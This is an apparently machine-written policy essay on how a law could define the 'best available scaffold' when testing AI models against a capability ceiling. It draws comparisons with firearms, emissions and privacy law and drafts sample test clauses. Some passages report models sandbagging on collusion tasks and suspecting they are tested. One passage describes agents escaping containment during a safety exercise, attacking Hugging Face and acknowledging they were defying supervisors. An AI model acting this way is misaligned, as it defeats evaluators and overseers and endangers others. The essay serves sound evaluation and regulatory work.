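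## Whether "best available scaffold" can be defined

The EU Code's "state-of-the-art" elicitation and OpenAI's "strongest credible" set-up suggest a ceiling that makes a model illegal if it exceeds the stated level in the best available scaffold. Such a clause would keep up with new scaffolds, and a developer could not satisfy it with a weak test, but "available" can cover almost anything.

Let E be the set of elicitation conditions that the law lets a tester use. The standard is then

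C(m, E) = max S(m, e), over every e in E

and the model is legal if C(m, E) ≤ c. Adding conditions to E can raise the maximum but never lower it, so whoever decides what belongs in E also decides which models are legal.

### What "available" leaves open

Which scaffolds are available depends on who is using the model. A customer of a hosted model can use published software and whatever settings the developer offers. The developer also has its private scaffolds and the engineers who trained the model, and a foreign intelligence service may have tools that nobody else knows about. For a ban on selling a model, the natural standard is what a customer can use. But Sanders and Casar would also ban the development of superintelligence, and while a model is in development, its developers are best placed to use it. E should then include their private scaffolds, which an outside tester cannot try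 unless the law compels the developer to hand them over.

The definition also needs a date. Published scaffolds accumulate, so C(m, E) tends to rise even though the model's weights stay the same. If the date is the day of use, anyone running an old model has to follow scaffold research to know whether they are breaking the law.

There is no natural limit on cost either. AISI found that success on its hacking tasks rises by about the same amount each time the token budget doubles. If each doubling adds three points, raising the budget from $10 to $10,240 an attempt (ten doublings) adds 30 points, and a rich attacker could afford the larger budget. It is also unclear whether a scaffold counts as available if nobody has written it yet but an automated search would find it for $200,000.

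"Best" can mean best for the whole test or best for each kind of task. Suppose a test is half programming and half web research, and the tester has two scaffolds.

| | Programming | Web research | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold A | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Scaffold B | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| The better scaffold for each kind of task | 80% | 70% | 75% |

Under a ceiling of 60%, the model is legal if the tester must choose one scaffold and illegal if he may switch. The case is realistic, since Li and colleagues found that the best scaffold for four of their five models varied from one set of tasks to another. A user can also switch easily by writing a few lines of code that send each task to the right scaffold. But a tester who picked a scaffold for each task after seeing which one succeeded would be measuring something close to pass@k, with the scaffolds as the attempts.

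### Scaffolds that contain the answers

The biggest gap in the phrase is that it doesn't limit what a scaffold may contain. ARC Prize's demonstration scaffold, which replays human players' moves, scores 100% on the public games whatever model it runs. If E includes a scaffold of that kind, C(m, E) is 100% for every m, and the law bans every model, even one that produces random text.

A scaffold that calls a stronger model has nearly the same effect. If it forwards each task to GPT-6 Astra and returns the reply, a small model from 2023 will score about as well as Astra. Both extremes are easy to exclude by name, but many ordinary scaffolds lie between them and a bare command line, such as those that contain a page of strategies, a library that solves part of the problem, or a second model that summarises long documents.

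Running an old, legal model in the same scaffold helps sort these cases. In the invented scores below, the scaffold with better memory widens the new model's lead, while the scaffold with access to a stronger model nearly removes it.

| Scaffold | Old model | New model | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22% | 48% | 26 |
| Better memory | 35% | 71% | 36 |
| Access to a stronger model | 91% | 93% | 2 |

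A regulator could therefore admit a scaffold to E only if the old model scores below some level b with it. That rule is not enough, because someone could write a scaffold that recognises the new model and gives the answers only to it. The law would also have to exclude scaffolds that contain stored solutions to the test's tasks, or helper models that outscore the tested model in a plain scaffold. Regulators would have to have someone read the code to enforce these exclusions, but the exclusions are definite enough to write down.

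A strong model may refuse a dangerous request but answer harmless-looking parts of it, so an attacker could use a weaker, unguarded model to divide the request up. The weaker model's test can still exclude stronger helpers, because the capability comes from the strong model. A ceiling test of the strong model should already measure what it can do when it doesn't refuse.

### The objection that a test cannot give an upper bound

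Even if a legislature settles all of this and defines E exactly, the regulator cannot try everything in E. It tries a smaller set of conditions, E′, and learns only that C(m, E) is at least C(m, E′). To declare the model legal, it needs to know that C(m, E) is at most c, and no number of failed attempts to exceed c establishes that.

Barnett and Thiergart list this first among their fundamental limits on evaluations, which more thorough testing cannot remove. If testers can't get a model to do a task, that is weak evidence that the model is unable to do it, because more training, a new scaffold or an unfamiliar way of interacting with the model might work. Even on benchmarks where scores haven't jumped suddenly, as GPT-4 Turbo's did, people often keep getting better results from the same model.

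They add that a model can pick up a skill from material in its context, such as a manual or a few solved examples, with no change to its weights. If it has part of each skill that a dangerous task requires, a tester can't easily predict whether it could acquire the rest this way. A model that narrowly fails the test for each skill looks safe, but it might pass all of them if given the right documents.

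The test tasks are a further weakness because they only stand in for dangerous acts. Barnett and Thiergart point out in their earlier paper that failure on a stand-in is reassuring only if the dangerous task requires the ability to do the stand-in. If it doesn't, even perfect elicitation on the official test would not set an upper limit on the danger.

This objection is right as a claim about everything a model could ever do, and better scaffolds will not answer it. It would defeat a law banning any model that could exceed the ceiling with some scaffold, known or unknown, because no developer could prove compliance and no regulator could certify it.

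### Bounding what people can do with a model

Legislators can write a narrower law about what a specified kind of person could achieve with specified means. Barnett and Thiergart concede much of this for misuse, because beating the attackers is difficult but doesn't require searching all of E.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls this task human-bounding elicitation. It places a limit on how far a human adversary could get by modifying or using a model, for instance through fine-tuning or scaffolding. A team of testers stands in for the adversary, and the limit holds if the team is more capable than the people it represents. In the post's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all the likely attackers combined, and each is probably more skilled.

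It matters that the team is compared with the whole pool of attackers, because a hundred amateurs working separately are more likely to make a lucky discovery than one is. The team would not outdo everyone in the world who publishes scaffolds, and Redwood Research doubts that any developer could build a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community. But the team can read whatever that community publishes, just as the terrorists can, so it keeps its advantage over them at any given time.

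The advantage lasts only as long as the published methods stay the same. Redwood proposes forecasting improvements and repeating the evaluation as scaffolds and training methods advance. This works if the model stays on the developer's secure servers, where the developer can restrict it after a bad result. If the weights are public, no one can recall the model when a later test shows that it exceeds the limit. A standard for open-weight models therefore has to include an allowance, based on a forecast, for scaffolds that do not exist yet.

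States are the hardest adversaries to simulate. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that this may matter less while models do not significantly exceed human abilities, because a state could pursue its aims directly instead of spending heavily on elicitation. They make an exception for AI that surpasses people or lets an attacker automate work on a new scale. A ban on superintelligence mostly concerns that exception, so their argument mostly does not apply to it.

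### What a model might do by itself

Redwood's other category, generalization-bounding elicitation, covers dangerous behaviour that something in deployment might trigger. For example, a sandbagging model might use its full ability only after the test.

Reserving some tasks for the final test protects against overfitted scaffolds but does not solve this problem. Redwood Research describes a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains the model to do its best on five and tests it on the other five. If the model deliberately underperforms only when asked to collude with other AI systems, and that task is among the five in the test, the training does not correct this. The developer sees a low score and may wrongly conclude that the model cannot collude.

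Human demonstrations may also be a poor guide to a model's best methods. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as human participants. According to the post, the models of its day probably could not sandbag selectively. That assumption is less safe for later models, given the signs that GPT-5.5 suspected it was being tested.

A scaffold standard can address only the human case, because E consists of the tools testers build and the instructions they give. A system acting on its own may write its own tools, start copies of itself, or try harder than it did in the test, and no list of scaffolds available to people limits any of that. This is a large gap in the American proposal. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders' announcement cited the attack on the AI company Hugging Face by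 OpenAI agents that had escaped containment during a safety exercise. The agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions, so an outside attacker's skill would have been the wrong measure of what they could do.

### Guns that "may readily be converted"

Laws already use vague phrases about what people could do with a thing. The US Gun Control Act of 1968 covers any weapon that "may readily be converted to expel a projectile by the action of an explosive". In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule that applied the Act to kits for assembling untraceable "ghost guns". Congress wrote the phrase, ATF interprets it through rules and rulings on particular products, and the courts decide whether ATF has exceeded its authority.

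ATF's proposed definition, quoted in Small Arms Review, describes a "readily" completed process as "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", though not necessarily the quickest or easiest. To apply it, ATF weighs eight factors, which TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic* (2026) lists as time, ease, expertise, equipment, expense, availability of parts, scope and feasibility. ATF may also consider other factors.

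The rule survived its first major challenge in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Justice Gorsuch, writing for seven justices, took his standard from the statute, which expressly counts a starter gun as a weapon. A starter gun fires blanks, so it can fall under the Act only because someone can readily convert it to fire live rounds. A person with no special knowledge can do that in less than an hour with a common power tool. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen a "Buy Build Shoot" kit made a working pistol from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and instructions from YouTube. Gorsuch reasoned that if a starter gun meets the test, a kit that takes no more time, effort, skill or equipment to complete must meet it too.

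This reasoning settles easy cases but leaves the boundary open. Gorsuch compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap. The challengers had argued that the Act could never cover such kits, so one qualifying kit was enough to reject their argument. He left harder products to later cases.

ATF lost one of those cases in August 2026, when Judge Reed O'Connor, of a federal court in Texas, held that key parts of the rule were unconstitutionally vague. The U.S. Supreme Court had not decided that question. According to The Firearm Blog's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*, he objected that the rule gave no firm threshold for weighing the eight factors and that the test amounted to "guesswork and intuition". TechSpot reports that his injunction protects only the company Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment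 Foundation. He also relied on the constitutional right to bear arms, and AI developers have no equivalent right.

Other courts have been more tolerant of the word "readily," which also appears in the definition of a machine gun. ATF notes that courts have repeatedly upheld it there against claims of vagueness, including in a 1973 Connecticut case. The combined record suggests that a word like "readily" can survive in a criminal statute, but that a long list of unweighted factors doesn't make it much clearer.

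The comparison with AI fails at several points. ATF knew before its test that the kit could become a pistol, because it contained the parts of one, and only had to time the work. A regulator examining a model does not know whether any amount of work will produce the forbidden capability. The kit's purpose is also obvious from its name, and Gorsuch relied on that when he called it a weapon. A general-purpose model, by contrast, has no single intended end product.

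Gun kits and scaffolds also differ in who has to do the conversion work. Every buyer of a gun kit has to do the drilling, but one team may spend three months on a scaffold that everyone else can then install in minutes. The starter gun has been a stable standard for comparison since 1968, but an equivalent for AI could be out of date within a year.

A dispute about the tools sold with gun parts is a closer analogy to scaffolds. When ATF classifies an unfinished frame, the part of a gun that holds the firing mechanism, the 2022 rule lets it consider any templates, instructions and marketing materials that the seller supplies. Justice Thomas objected in dissent that these are separate from the object being classified, and the majority did not decide the question. A scaffold that a developer ships with its model resembles a seller's template, so it seems fair to count it. A scaffold that a stranger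 publishes a year later is more like the YouTube video, because the developer did not make it and may be unable to remove it.

### Two European standards

The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 uses almost the same phrase as the scaffold standard, requiring permits for large plants to reflect the "best available techniques". A technique is available if an industry can adopt it on a realistic scale, under economically and technically viable conditions, and if the operator can reasonably get access to it. The definition therefore expressly covers cost and who must have access, though it still depends on judgement.

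Plant operators rarely have to make that judgement. Representatives of the member states, the industries concerned, environmental groups and the European Commission exchange data on how well existing plants perform. The Commission then adopts conclusions that describe the best techniques for each industry and usually give the range of emissions that plants achieve with them. A national or local authority uses that range to set limits in each plant's permit. The operator therefore has a specific number to comply with, rather than a vague phrase, before anyone can punish him for exceeding a limit.

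AI regulators could copy this procedure, but they would need to run it much faster. The Commission has aimed to revise each reference document within eight years, and the directive generally gives authorities four more years to update permits to match. Within six months, ARC Prize went from rejecting any "harness" on its official leaderboard to reporting results with two of them.

The European standard also has a different purpose, which is to describe what a law-abiding operator must do to reduce harm, so it can reasonably exclude techniques that cost the operator too much. A ceiling on misuse depends instead on what an attacker would pay to cause harm. Measurement differs too, because an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions whichever technique the plant uses, but nobody can measure a model's capability without choosing a scaffold.

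The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, comes closer. It does not apply to anonymous data, and under Recital 26, whether data are anonymous depends on the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, either by the company that holds the data or by another person. The factors include the cost and time of identification, the technology available when the company processes the data, and technological developments. Much of the recital would work as a scaffold standard if "identify a person" were replaced with "make the model exceed the ceiling".

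The company holding the data first judges whether it is anonymous, a data protection authority can overrule the company, and the courts make the final decision. The standard doesn't need amending when a new matching technique appears, because the technique becomes relevant as soon as someone is reasonably likely to use it. A version of the upper-bound objection applies in EU law too, since failing to identify anyone in a data set is weak evidence that nobody can. For example, Netflix published film ratings in 2006 with the customers' names removed, and two researchers later matched some of them to signed reviews on another website. Even so, the law separates anonymous data from personal data for most purposes.

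One limit that judges have placed on the test, the exclusion of illegal means, would be dangerous in an AI ceiling. In *Breyer* (2016), a case about the internet addresses of visitors to German government websites, the EU's Court of Justice held that a means is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it takes disproportionate effort. A ceiling has to assume that criminals will use illegal means, including stolen model weights.

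Under the court's later decision in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the same coded data may be personal for a company that has the key and anonymous for one that does not. A model may likewise be dangerous when an expert uses it and harmless when an amateur does, but a ban has to give one answer for the model. The consequences of an error also differ. A company that is unsure whether its data are personal can treat them as personal and accept the extra duties, while a developer that is unsure whether a ban covers its model can only give up the model.

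### Reading "can easily be modified to exhibit"

Under the September summary of the American bill, whether a new scaffold counts as a modification depends on whether the "system" includes the scaffold. If it does, replacing the scaffold plainly modifies the system. If the system is the model alone, a new scaffold modifies nothing, but a prosecutor could argue that the model already "exhibits" whatever it does when someone runs it properly. Either argument brings scaffolds into the definition, but the first is more convincing because under the second, the words about modification would cover only changes to the weights.

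The word "easily" is harder to define. The entries below are rough judgements of three ways to get more capability from a model, based on the eight firearms factors. "Scope" means how much of the model has to change, and "feasibility" means whether the process would damage it.

| Factor | Installing a published scaffold | Writing a new scaffold | Fine-tuning the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes or hours | Days to months | Days to weeks, plus time to collect examples |
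| Ease | Follow the instructions | Repeated trial and error | Repeated trial and error |
| Expertise | Basic programming | Experience with agents, often also with the subject | Experience of training models |
| Equipment | A computer and access to the model | The same, with many trial runs | Rented processors or the developer's service |
| Availability of parts | Free to download | Mostly free to download | Needs weights or a service, and suitable examples |
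| Expense | Little beyond the cost of running the model | Up to hundreds of thousands of dollars | From a little to a great deal |
| Scope | Weights unchanged | Weights unchanged | Weights changed |
| Feasibility | Seldom harms the model | Seldom harms the model | May weaken other abilities |

Installing a published scaffold and turning on documented features of the developer's service are both easy on every factor. Turning on those features accounts for most of the gap between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. On any sensible reading, a system that needs only those features turned on can "easily be modified" to reach the higher score.

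ATF's factors conflict when applied to writing a new scaffold. A specialist may need only a few days and free software, so the work is quick and cheap, but it isn't easy for anyone else. Under ATF's approach, a regulator could weigh speed and cost against expertise. A defendant could reply that Congress wrote "easily", that ease is only one of ATF's eight factors, and that a task beyond most programmers isn't easy however little it costs. Because the factors have no set weights, neither side is clearly right.

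After the specialist publishes the scaffold, the same modification belongs in the table's first column. That publication makes the model illegal, though its developer had no part in it and may not hear of it for weeks. A sensible reading would judge how easy the modification is for someone using what is public on a stated date, without counting work that nobody has yet done. This would miss a model for which someone could build a good scaffold in a week, so the regulator's own testers would have to do that work before release.

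The summary also requires the system to match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Ten easy modifications might each bring the model to human level in one domain without producing a single system that matches people in all ten. Since a user can bundle the ten scaffolds and send each task to the right one, the bundle should count as one modified system. The drafters could remove much of the doubt about which modifications are easy by naming an example in the statute, as Congress did with the starter gun. If the law stated that installing a published scaffold counts as an easy modification, a court could ask whether another change took more time, skill or money than that.

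### Which version could support a prison sentence

"The highest score on a published list of scaffolds, within a stated budget" can be defined precisely. A developer can run every scaffold on the list and know whether its model is under the ceiling, apart from random error and the upward bias from picking the highest of several scores. But the list will not include scaffolds invented later.

"The highest score that a specified actor could reach by a specified date" is also definable if the law fixes the actor's skill, access and budget, the tasks, and what a scaffold may contain. Someone must still judge, as a question of fact, whether the testers were as good as the actor. Courts and agencies make such judgements under all three existing laws, and under two of them an agency can reduce the uncertainty for a particular company before anyone breaks the law. "The highest score in any scaffold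 that could exist" cannot serve as a legal test, because every model fails it if a scaffold may contain anything, and nobody can show that a model passes even if the law limits the contents. Even the specified-actor definition does not fit a system acting on its own, because there is no actor to specify.

The remaining vagueness matters more when the penalty is prison. Under American constitutional law, a criminal statute is void if it doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or if it gives too much discretion to those who enforce it. Suppose the ceiling is 60%, and a model scores 50% under the narrowest reasonable reading of E and 65% under the widest. Whether its developer has committed a crime then depends on which reading applies, and he may not find that out until his trial. American courts also apply the rule of lenity, which resolves a serious ambiguity in a criminal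 law in the defendant's favour. A court could therefore adopt the narrowest reading of "best available scaffold", which would allow the under-elicited testing that the phrase was meant to prevent.

In his concurring opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's ghost-gun case, Justice Kavanaugh accepted that the line between legal and illegal kits was unclear, although violations can lead to prison. He was reassured that most of the offences concerned must be committed "willfully", which means prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew his conduct was unlawful. He was more worried about violations of the background-check rules, where prosecutors need to prove only that the defendant knew the relevant facts. Sanders and Casar propose a prison term for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the prohibitions. "Attempts" normally implies intent, but their summary doesn't specify what the person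 must have known.

A seller who has seen a gun kit knows what is in it, but an AI developer can know everything about how it trained a model without knowing that some scaffold raises the model's capability above the ceiling. A law that punishes only knowing violations rightly protects that developer. It also gives every developer a reason not to look for such scaffolds, unless the law makes thorough testing a separate duty and punishes those who neglect it.

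Justice Sotomayor thought the worry about notice was unfounded, partly because a manufacturer in doubt can send its product to ATF for a ruling, and failing to do so might suggest willfulness. An AI agency could also offer rulings, but it would need far longer to assess a model than ATF needs to assess a parts kit, and a new scaffold could soon undermine the ruling. A developer who relied on a ruling in good faith should not face prison because of a scaffold someone else built later. Prison is easier to justify for a developer who hid test results from the agency, or who kept the model running after the agency said it had exceeded the ceiling.

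## Writing the test conditions into a ceiling

A ceiling of 60% can mean the same thing to every developer only if its drafters write down the whole test. The sample clauses below do so for an invented law, with illustrative numbers. The duties belong in the statute, and most of the numbers belong in a schedule that an agency can revise.

### What the clause has to fix

| Condition | Sample wording |
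|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | The developer must submit the exact weights it plans to release, and a version without safety training or filters. The higher score counts. |
| Prompt and reasoning effort | The tester must record every prompt in full, run the model at the highest reasoning effort on offer and at one lower setting, and choose between them on the tuning tasks. |
| Tools | The model must have a command line, a file editor, lasting notes and every tool in the schedule. It must have internet access, except to sites that publish solutions. |
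| Permitted scaffolds | The tester may use any scaffold that holds no stored solutions and calls no model stronger than the one under test. An old, legal model must score below 50% in the same scaffold. |
| Attempts and selection | The model gets five attempts at each task. If a user could recognise a success, one success is enough. Otherwise only the attempt that the model selects counts. |
| Token budget | Each attempt may use 50 million tokens. If the last doubling of the budget raised the score by more than two points, the tester must double it again, up to a cost of $100 an attempt. |
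| Elicitation effort and cut-off date | Four engineers with experience of agents must work for three weeks, starting from the scaffolds that are public on the first day. They must then run their chosen scaffold once on tasks they have not seen. |
| Cheating and refusals | The tester must close the loophole or remove the cause of the refusal, then rerun the task. If that fails, the tester must report the task as unresolved. |
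| Who runs the test | The agency, or a laboratory that it chooses and pays, must run the test. The developer must hand over its own best score and the scaffold that produced it. |
| Human comparison | Where the ceiling is a human score, working professionals must attempt the same tasks with the same documents and software, but no AI, for up to two days each. |
| Room for chance | The final test must have at least 1,000 tasks. The agency may approve a model only if its score is at least two standard errors below the ceiling. |

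With 1,000 tasks and a score near 60%, two standard errors come to about three points, so the agency could approve a model at 56% but not one at 58%. A criminal court should convict only if the score is at least about three points above the ceiling. The developer of a model at 58% could not sell it, but would have committed no crime by building it.

The same split between agency and court applies to unresolved tasks. Suppose a model solves 57% of the tasks without cheating and another 6% by cheating, and nobody can close the loophole. The agency should count the 6% as solved and withhold approval based on a score of 63%, while the court should count them as failed and acquit based on a score of 57%.

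The clauses on tools and scaffolds are short because a schedule has to supply the detail. Zhang and colleagues offer a template, a "harness card" with seven headings. Its fields include the time limit for each command, the format of error messages, which errors the scaffold retries, how it shortens a long context, and when a person must approve an action. They designed the card for disclosure, but a regulator could turn its fields into minimum settings. For example, if a card records a limit of 50 steps, the schedule could require tests to allow at least 50.

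Four engineers could comply with the effort clause by being present for three weeks and doing very little. Goemans and colleagues recommend that independent reviewers read the elicitation report along with transcripts of individual runs. They also suggest that testers follow agent benchmark leaderboards to see which techniques others use. Those leaderboards would help reviewers check whether the engineers had missed a scaffold that was public on the first day.

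The conditions under which people are tested can also decide whether a model is legal. If professionals score 55% in two hours without the internet and 70% in two days with it, a model that scores 62% is over the ceiling set by the first score but under the one set by the second. For tests of hacking skill, Goemans and colleagues suggest measuring how people perform with internet search alone. They warn that participants may lack the motivation of real attackers, which would make the human score too low and the ceiling too strict. Paying participants for each success should help.

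### Four designs and one invented case

Two invented models, X and Y, come up for approval under a ceiling of 60%. For simplicity, the scores below are exact.

| Test | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reference scaffold | 48% | 42% |
| Best of five listed scaffolds | 57% | Between 42% and 52% |
| Three-week funded search | 66% | 52% |
| Scaffold published eight months later | 72% | Not tested |

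(The list includes the reference scaffold and the search starts from the list, which is why Y's best listed score must lie between its other two.)

| Design | Model X | Model Y | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference scaffold, limit 60% | Permitted | Permitted | Permits X, which a funded team can take to 66% |
| Best of the listed panel, limit 60% | Permitted | Permitted | Permits X, by three points |
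| Search of bounded effort, limit 60% | Prohibited | Permitted | None in this case |
| Reference scaffold, limit lowered to 40% | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibits Y, whose highest known score is 52% |

With the reference scaffold, X scores 18 points lower than it would with a funded team. The panel recovers half of that gap. It also costs little to run when the tasks are short. Zhang and colleagues spent about $216 in total running three models in three scaffolds on 100 programming tasks. But developers would know which scaffolds were in the panel, and models often do worse with unfamiliar tools, so a developer that wanted a low score could train its model on tools unlike any in the panel.

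The search classifies both models correctly, but only because the team was good enough. A team that found two-thirds of the available 18 points would report 60% for X, which does not exceed the ceiling. The search also misses scaffolds invented later. The agency would approve a third model that scored 56% after the search, and that model would then reach 62% if it gained six points from the later scaffold, as X did.

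The lowered limit replaces the search with a guess about how much a model would gain from it. Let r be a model's score in the reference scaffold and g the gain that other people can get from better elicitation. The model is dangerous if r + g > 60, but the regulator bans it if r > 60 − m, where m is the margin. The two conditions are certain to agree only if every model's gain equals the margin. Here m is 20, while the search gained 18 points for X and 10 for Y. A limit of 45% would have separated the two models, but the regulator could have known that only by running the search on both. Even with a 20-point margin, the regulator would fail to ban a model that scored 39% in the reference scaffold and could gain 24 points, which would take it to 63%.

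The 40% limit would be better used to decide which models need a search. Both X and Y would then go to the funded team, which would prohibit X at 66% and clear Y at 52%. Models below 40% would need only the cheap test. Barnett and Thiergart describe a similar arrangement of "yellow lines", beyond which a developer may proceed only with extreme caution, and "red lines", at which it must stop. The arrangement still misses the model at 39%, so the agency should also search a random sample of models below the yellow line.

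### How large a margin

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a "safety buffer" to allow for later improvements, under which a developer's precautions begin at a lower level of capability than the one that causes concern. The developer can lower either the share of tasks that a model must pass or the success rate that counts as passing a task. The paper cites Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and the threshold as met if it passed half the tasks. Under that rule, a model that succeeds on one attempt in ten at every task passes all of them, although it would score only 10% on a test that allowed one attempt per task.

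Davidson and colleagues also estimated how much more training computation would have produced the same gain as such improvements. In one case, a model with 6 billion weights beat one with 175 billion on mathematics problems, although the larger model had taken about 26 times as much computation to train. The smaller model made 100 attempts at each problem, and a trained verifier chose the best. They conclude that improvements that take little computation can match the gain from a 10-fold or even 100-fold increase in training computation.

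*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) suggests that regulators could add a buffer of about an order of magnitude, so a law that treated models trained with 10²⁶ operations as dangerous would set its limit at 10²⁵. That buffer covers only the lower end of Davidson and colleagues' range, but they warn that their estimates are noisy and that researchers tend to publish results on tests that make a new technique look good. *Training Compute Thresholds* also expects the possible gains to have a limit for the foreseeable future.

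A ceiling on test scores needs a margin in points, and Zhang and colleagues' trial gives a rough idea of the size. When they replaced a minimal scaffold with one that managed memory, checked the work and recovered from errors, two of the three models gained 8.5 points and the third gained 13. A 10-point margin would have covered only the first two. All three scaffolds came from the same team, so a determined search might find larger gains. Davidson and colleagues say that larger models often benefit more from such techniques, so a margin based on last year's models may be too small for this year's.

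The margin can also depend on how the developer releases the model. Davidson and colleagues think a smaller buffer might be enough if the developer monitors how customers use the model and can block a dangerous technique. Suppose the limit after the search is 60% for a model that stays on the developer's servers and 50% for one with public weights. Y, at 52%, could be sold as a hosted service, but its developer could not publish the weights. If the later scaffold added six points to Y, as it did to X, Y would reach 58% and the restriction would prove unnecessary. It would still have done real harm to the developer and its users, but much less than banning Y altogether.

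### When to test again

X's best known score rises from 66% to 72% over eight months with no change to its weights, so a rule that required a new test only after further training would never apply to it. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) finds this gap in company frameworks. It quotes Google DeepMind's framework as calling for a new assessment when the company completes a round of further training, and Anthropic's as using a fourfold rise in "Effective Compute" or six months of accumulated improvements. OpenAI's covers any agentic system that represents "a substantial increase in the capability frontier", so a new scaffold could trigger it, but OpenAI judges what is substantial.

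Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues worry most about agents that rewrite their own scaffolds. For example, an agent stuck on a program whose tests fail at random might write a script that isolates the fault. If it keeps the script, it can check repairs that it could not check before, even though its weights have not changed. They therefore argue that auditors should track changes to the scaffold as well as to the model.

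This is still a hypothesis. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that would give a fixed model more and more tools, ending with the ability to write and save its own, but they have not run it. They also admit that they cannot draw a sharp line between ordinary reasoning and gaining a new tool, since even running a newly written test does a little of both. A duty to retest whenever an agent extends its own scaffold would therefore apply almost constantly. A more workable trigger would be the release of an agent that saves tools it has written and reuses them in later tasks. The tester should then run that agent after it has had time to build up a collection of tools.

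The margin may need revision. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), says that the company "may" test more often or adjust its alert threshold if progress makes its safety buffer inadequate. A ban needs to make revision mandatory when a measurable event occurs. For instance, the law could require the agency to widen a 20-point margin if more than one in ten of the models it searched in the past year had gained over 20 points.

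A sensible retest clause would require a new test after further training, a major change to the developer's own scaffold, the release of an agent that saves its own tools, or a credible report that an outsider has exceeded the ceiling. It would also require one at a fixed interval, such as every six months, because the other events may go unnoticed or unreported.

Whoever revises the test conditions should also have to list every change. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks. The developers' own accounts of their revisions did not identify 64% of the material changes by a strict standard, or 30% by a lenient one. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The exact percentages are uncertain because language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently.

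California requires a developer to publish a justification when it materially modifies its framework, and the EU Code requires signatories to send each update to the AI Office. Zhu argues that neither rule requires the developer to list what changed. An unannounced cut to the token budget in a ceiling's schedule could make a prohibited model legal. Zhu counts nine published versions of Anthropic's policy alone, which is also a reason to check the current text before copying the trigger quoted above.

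### Who must act when a later scaffold crosses the line

Suppose the agency used the listed panel and approved X at 57%. Eight months later, an outsider publishes the scaffold that takes X to 72%. Because the 72% might come from luck or from stored answers, the agency should first repeat the result on tasks the outsider has never seen and run an old, legal model in the same scaffold. If the result holds up, X is over the ceiling, and several people could be responsible for what happens next.

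| Person | Sample duty | When a penalty applies |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Report any credible result above the ceiling within three working days, and restrict or suspend the model when the agency orders it | If it hides a result or ignores an order |
| Author of the scaffold | Give the agency a copy on request | If the author built it to help someone commit a crime |
| Company that hosts the model for others | Stop offering the model after notice | If it continues after notice |
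| User | Stop running the model with that scaffold after public notice | If the user knowingly continues |
| Agency | Repeat the test within 30 days and publish the result | None, but the developer can appeal |

The developer should carry the main duty because it can act fastest. With a hosted model, it can turn off a feature the scaffold needs, limit how often customers may call the model, or withdraw the model. Blocking one scaffold works only temporarily, because its users can rewrite the prompts that identify it. The developer should not be punishable for the eight months before the notice, because it was relying on an approval.

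Making the scaffold's author liable for X's higher score would usually be a mistake. A scaffold that manages memory well has many harmless uses, and its author may never have run it with X. Liability would also discourage people from publishing the results from which the agency learns that a model needs retesting.

Goemans and colleagues propose that developers prepare for such a discovery before release by writing two documents, one on how they will revise the safety argument when circumstances change and one on how they will take the model offline quickly. They note that a developer has strong incentives not to shut down or withdraw a product. The agency should therefore have the power to order a suspension itself, and before approval it should require the developer to demonstrate that it can carry one out.

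If X's weights are public, no one can carry out a suspension. The agency can still order websites to remove the weights, forbid companies to host the model, and ask the scaffold's author to withdraw it. These steps make X harder to get and more expensive to run at scale, but they don't affect copies on private machines. The agency can also warn likely targets and help them fix the weaknesses X could exploit. Since most of the protection has to come before release, the test for an open model needs a wider margin and a fine-tuning stage.

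### Regulating the model or the assembled system

Another way to handle later scaffolds is to apply the ceiling to the model and scaffold together instead of the model alone. X would then be legal in the reference scaffold, where it scores 48%, and illegal in the later one, where it scores 72%. Whoever combined X with the later scaffold would be responsible, and the developer could keep selling X to customers who used it for ordinary work.

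This fits what Zhang and colleagues say about deployment. They accept that improving the scaffold really improves a working agent, and want to separate the model from the scaffold only when someone uses the score to compare models.

A ban on systems is much harder to enforce than a ban on models, though. Davidson and colleagues point out that few organisations can afford to train a leading model, while many can afford to improve one. A ban on systems would therefore have to cover anyone who can install software, not just a few known companies. Inspectors might never learn that a criminal had combined an approved model with a published scaffold on a rented server.

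It is also hard to define when a changed system counts as a new one. If changing any field of the harness card created a new system, a company would need fresh approval to change a time limit. But if only major changes counted, an agent that wrote and saved its own tools could become a very different system through hundreds of minor changes, without fresh approval. The agency could instead approve a range of configurations, with limits on tools, budget and saved code, and require a new test for anything outside that range.

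The model test works best for developers, and the system test works best for companies that build and operate powerful agents. A developer should have to pass the model test before it sells access or publishes weights, since that is the last point at which anyone can control every later use. Agent companies should have to test the systems they actually run, including any private scaffold that the model's developer has never seen. The three-week search would stop the release of X, which scored 66%. The other model scored 56% after the search and 62% with the later scaffold. The system rule would let the agency stop a company from running that model with that scaffold while the agency decided whether to withdraw the model itself.
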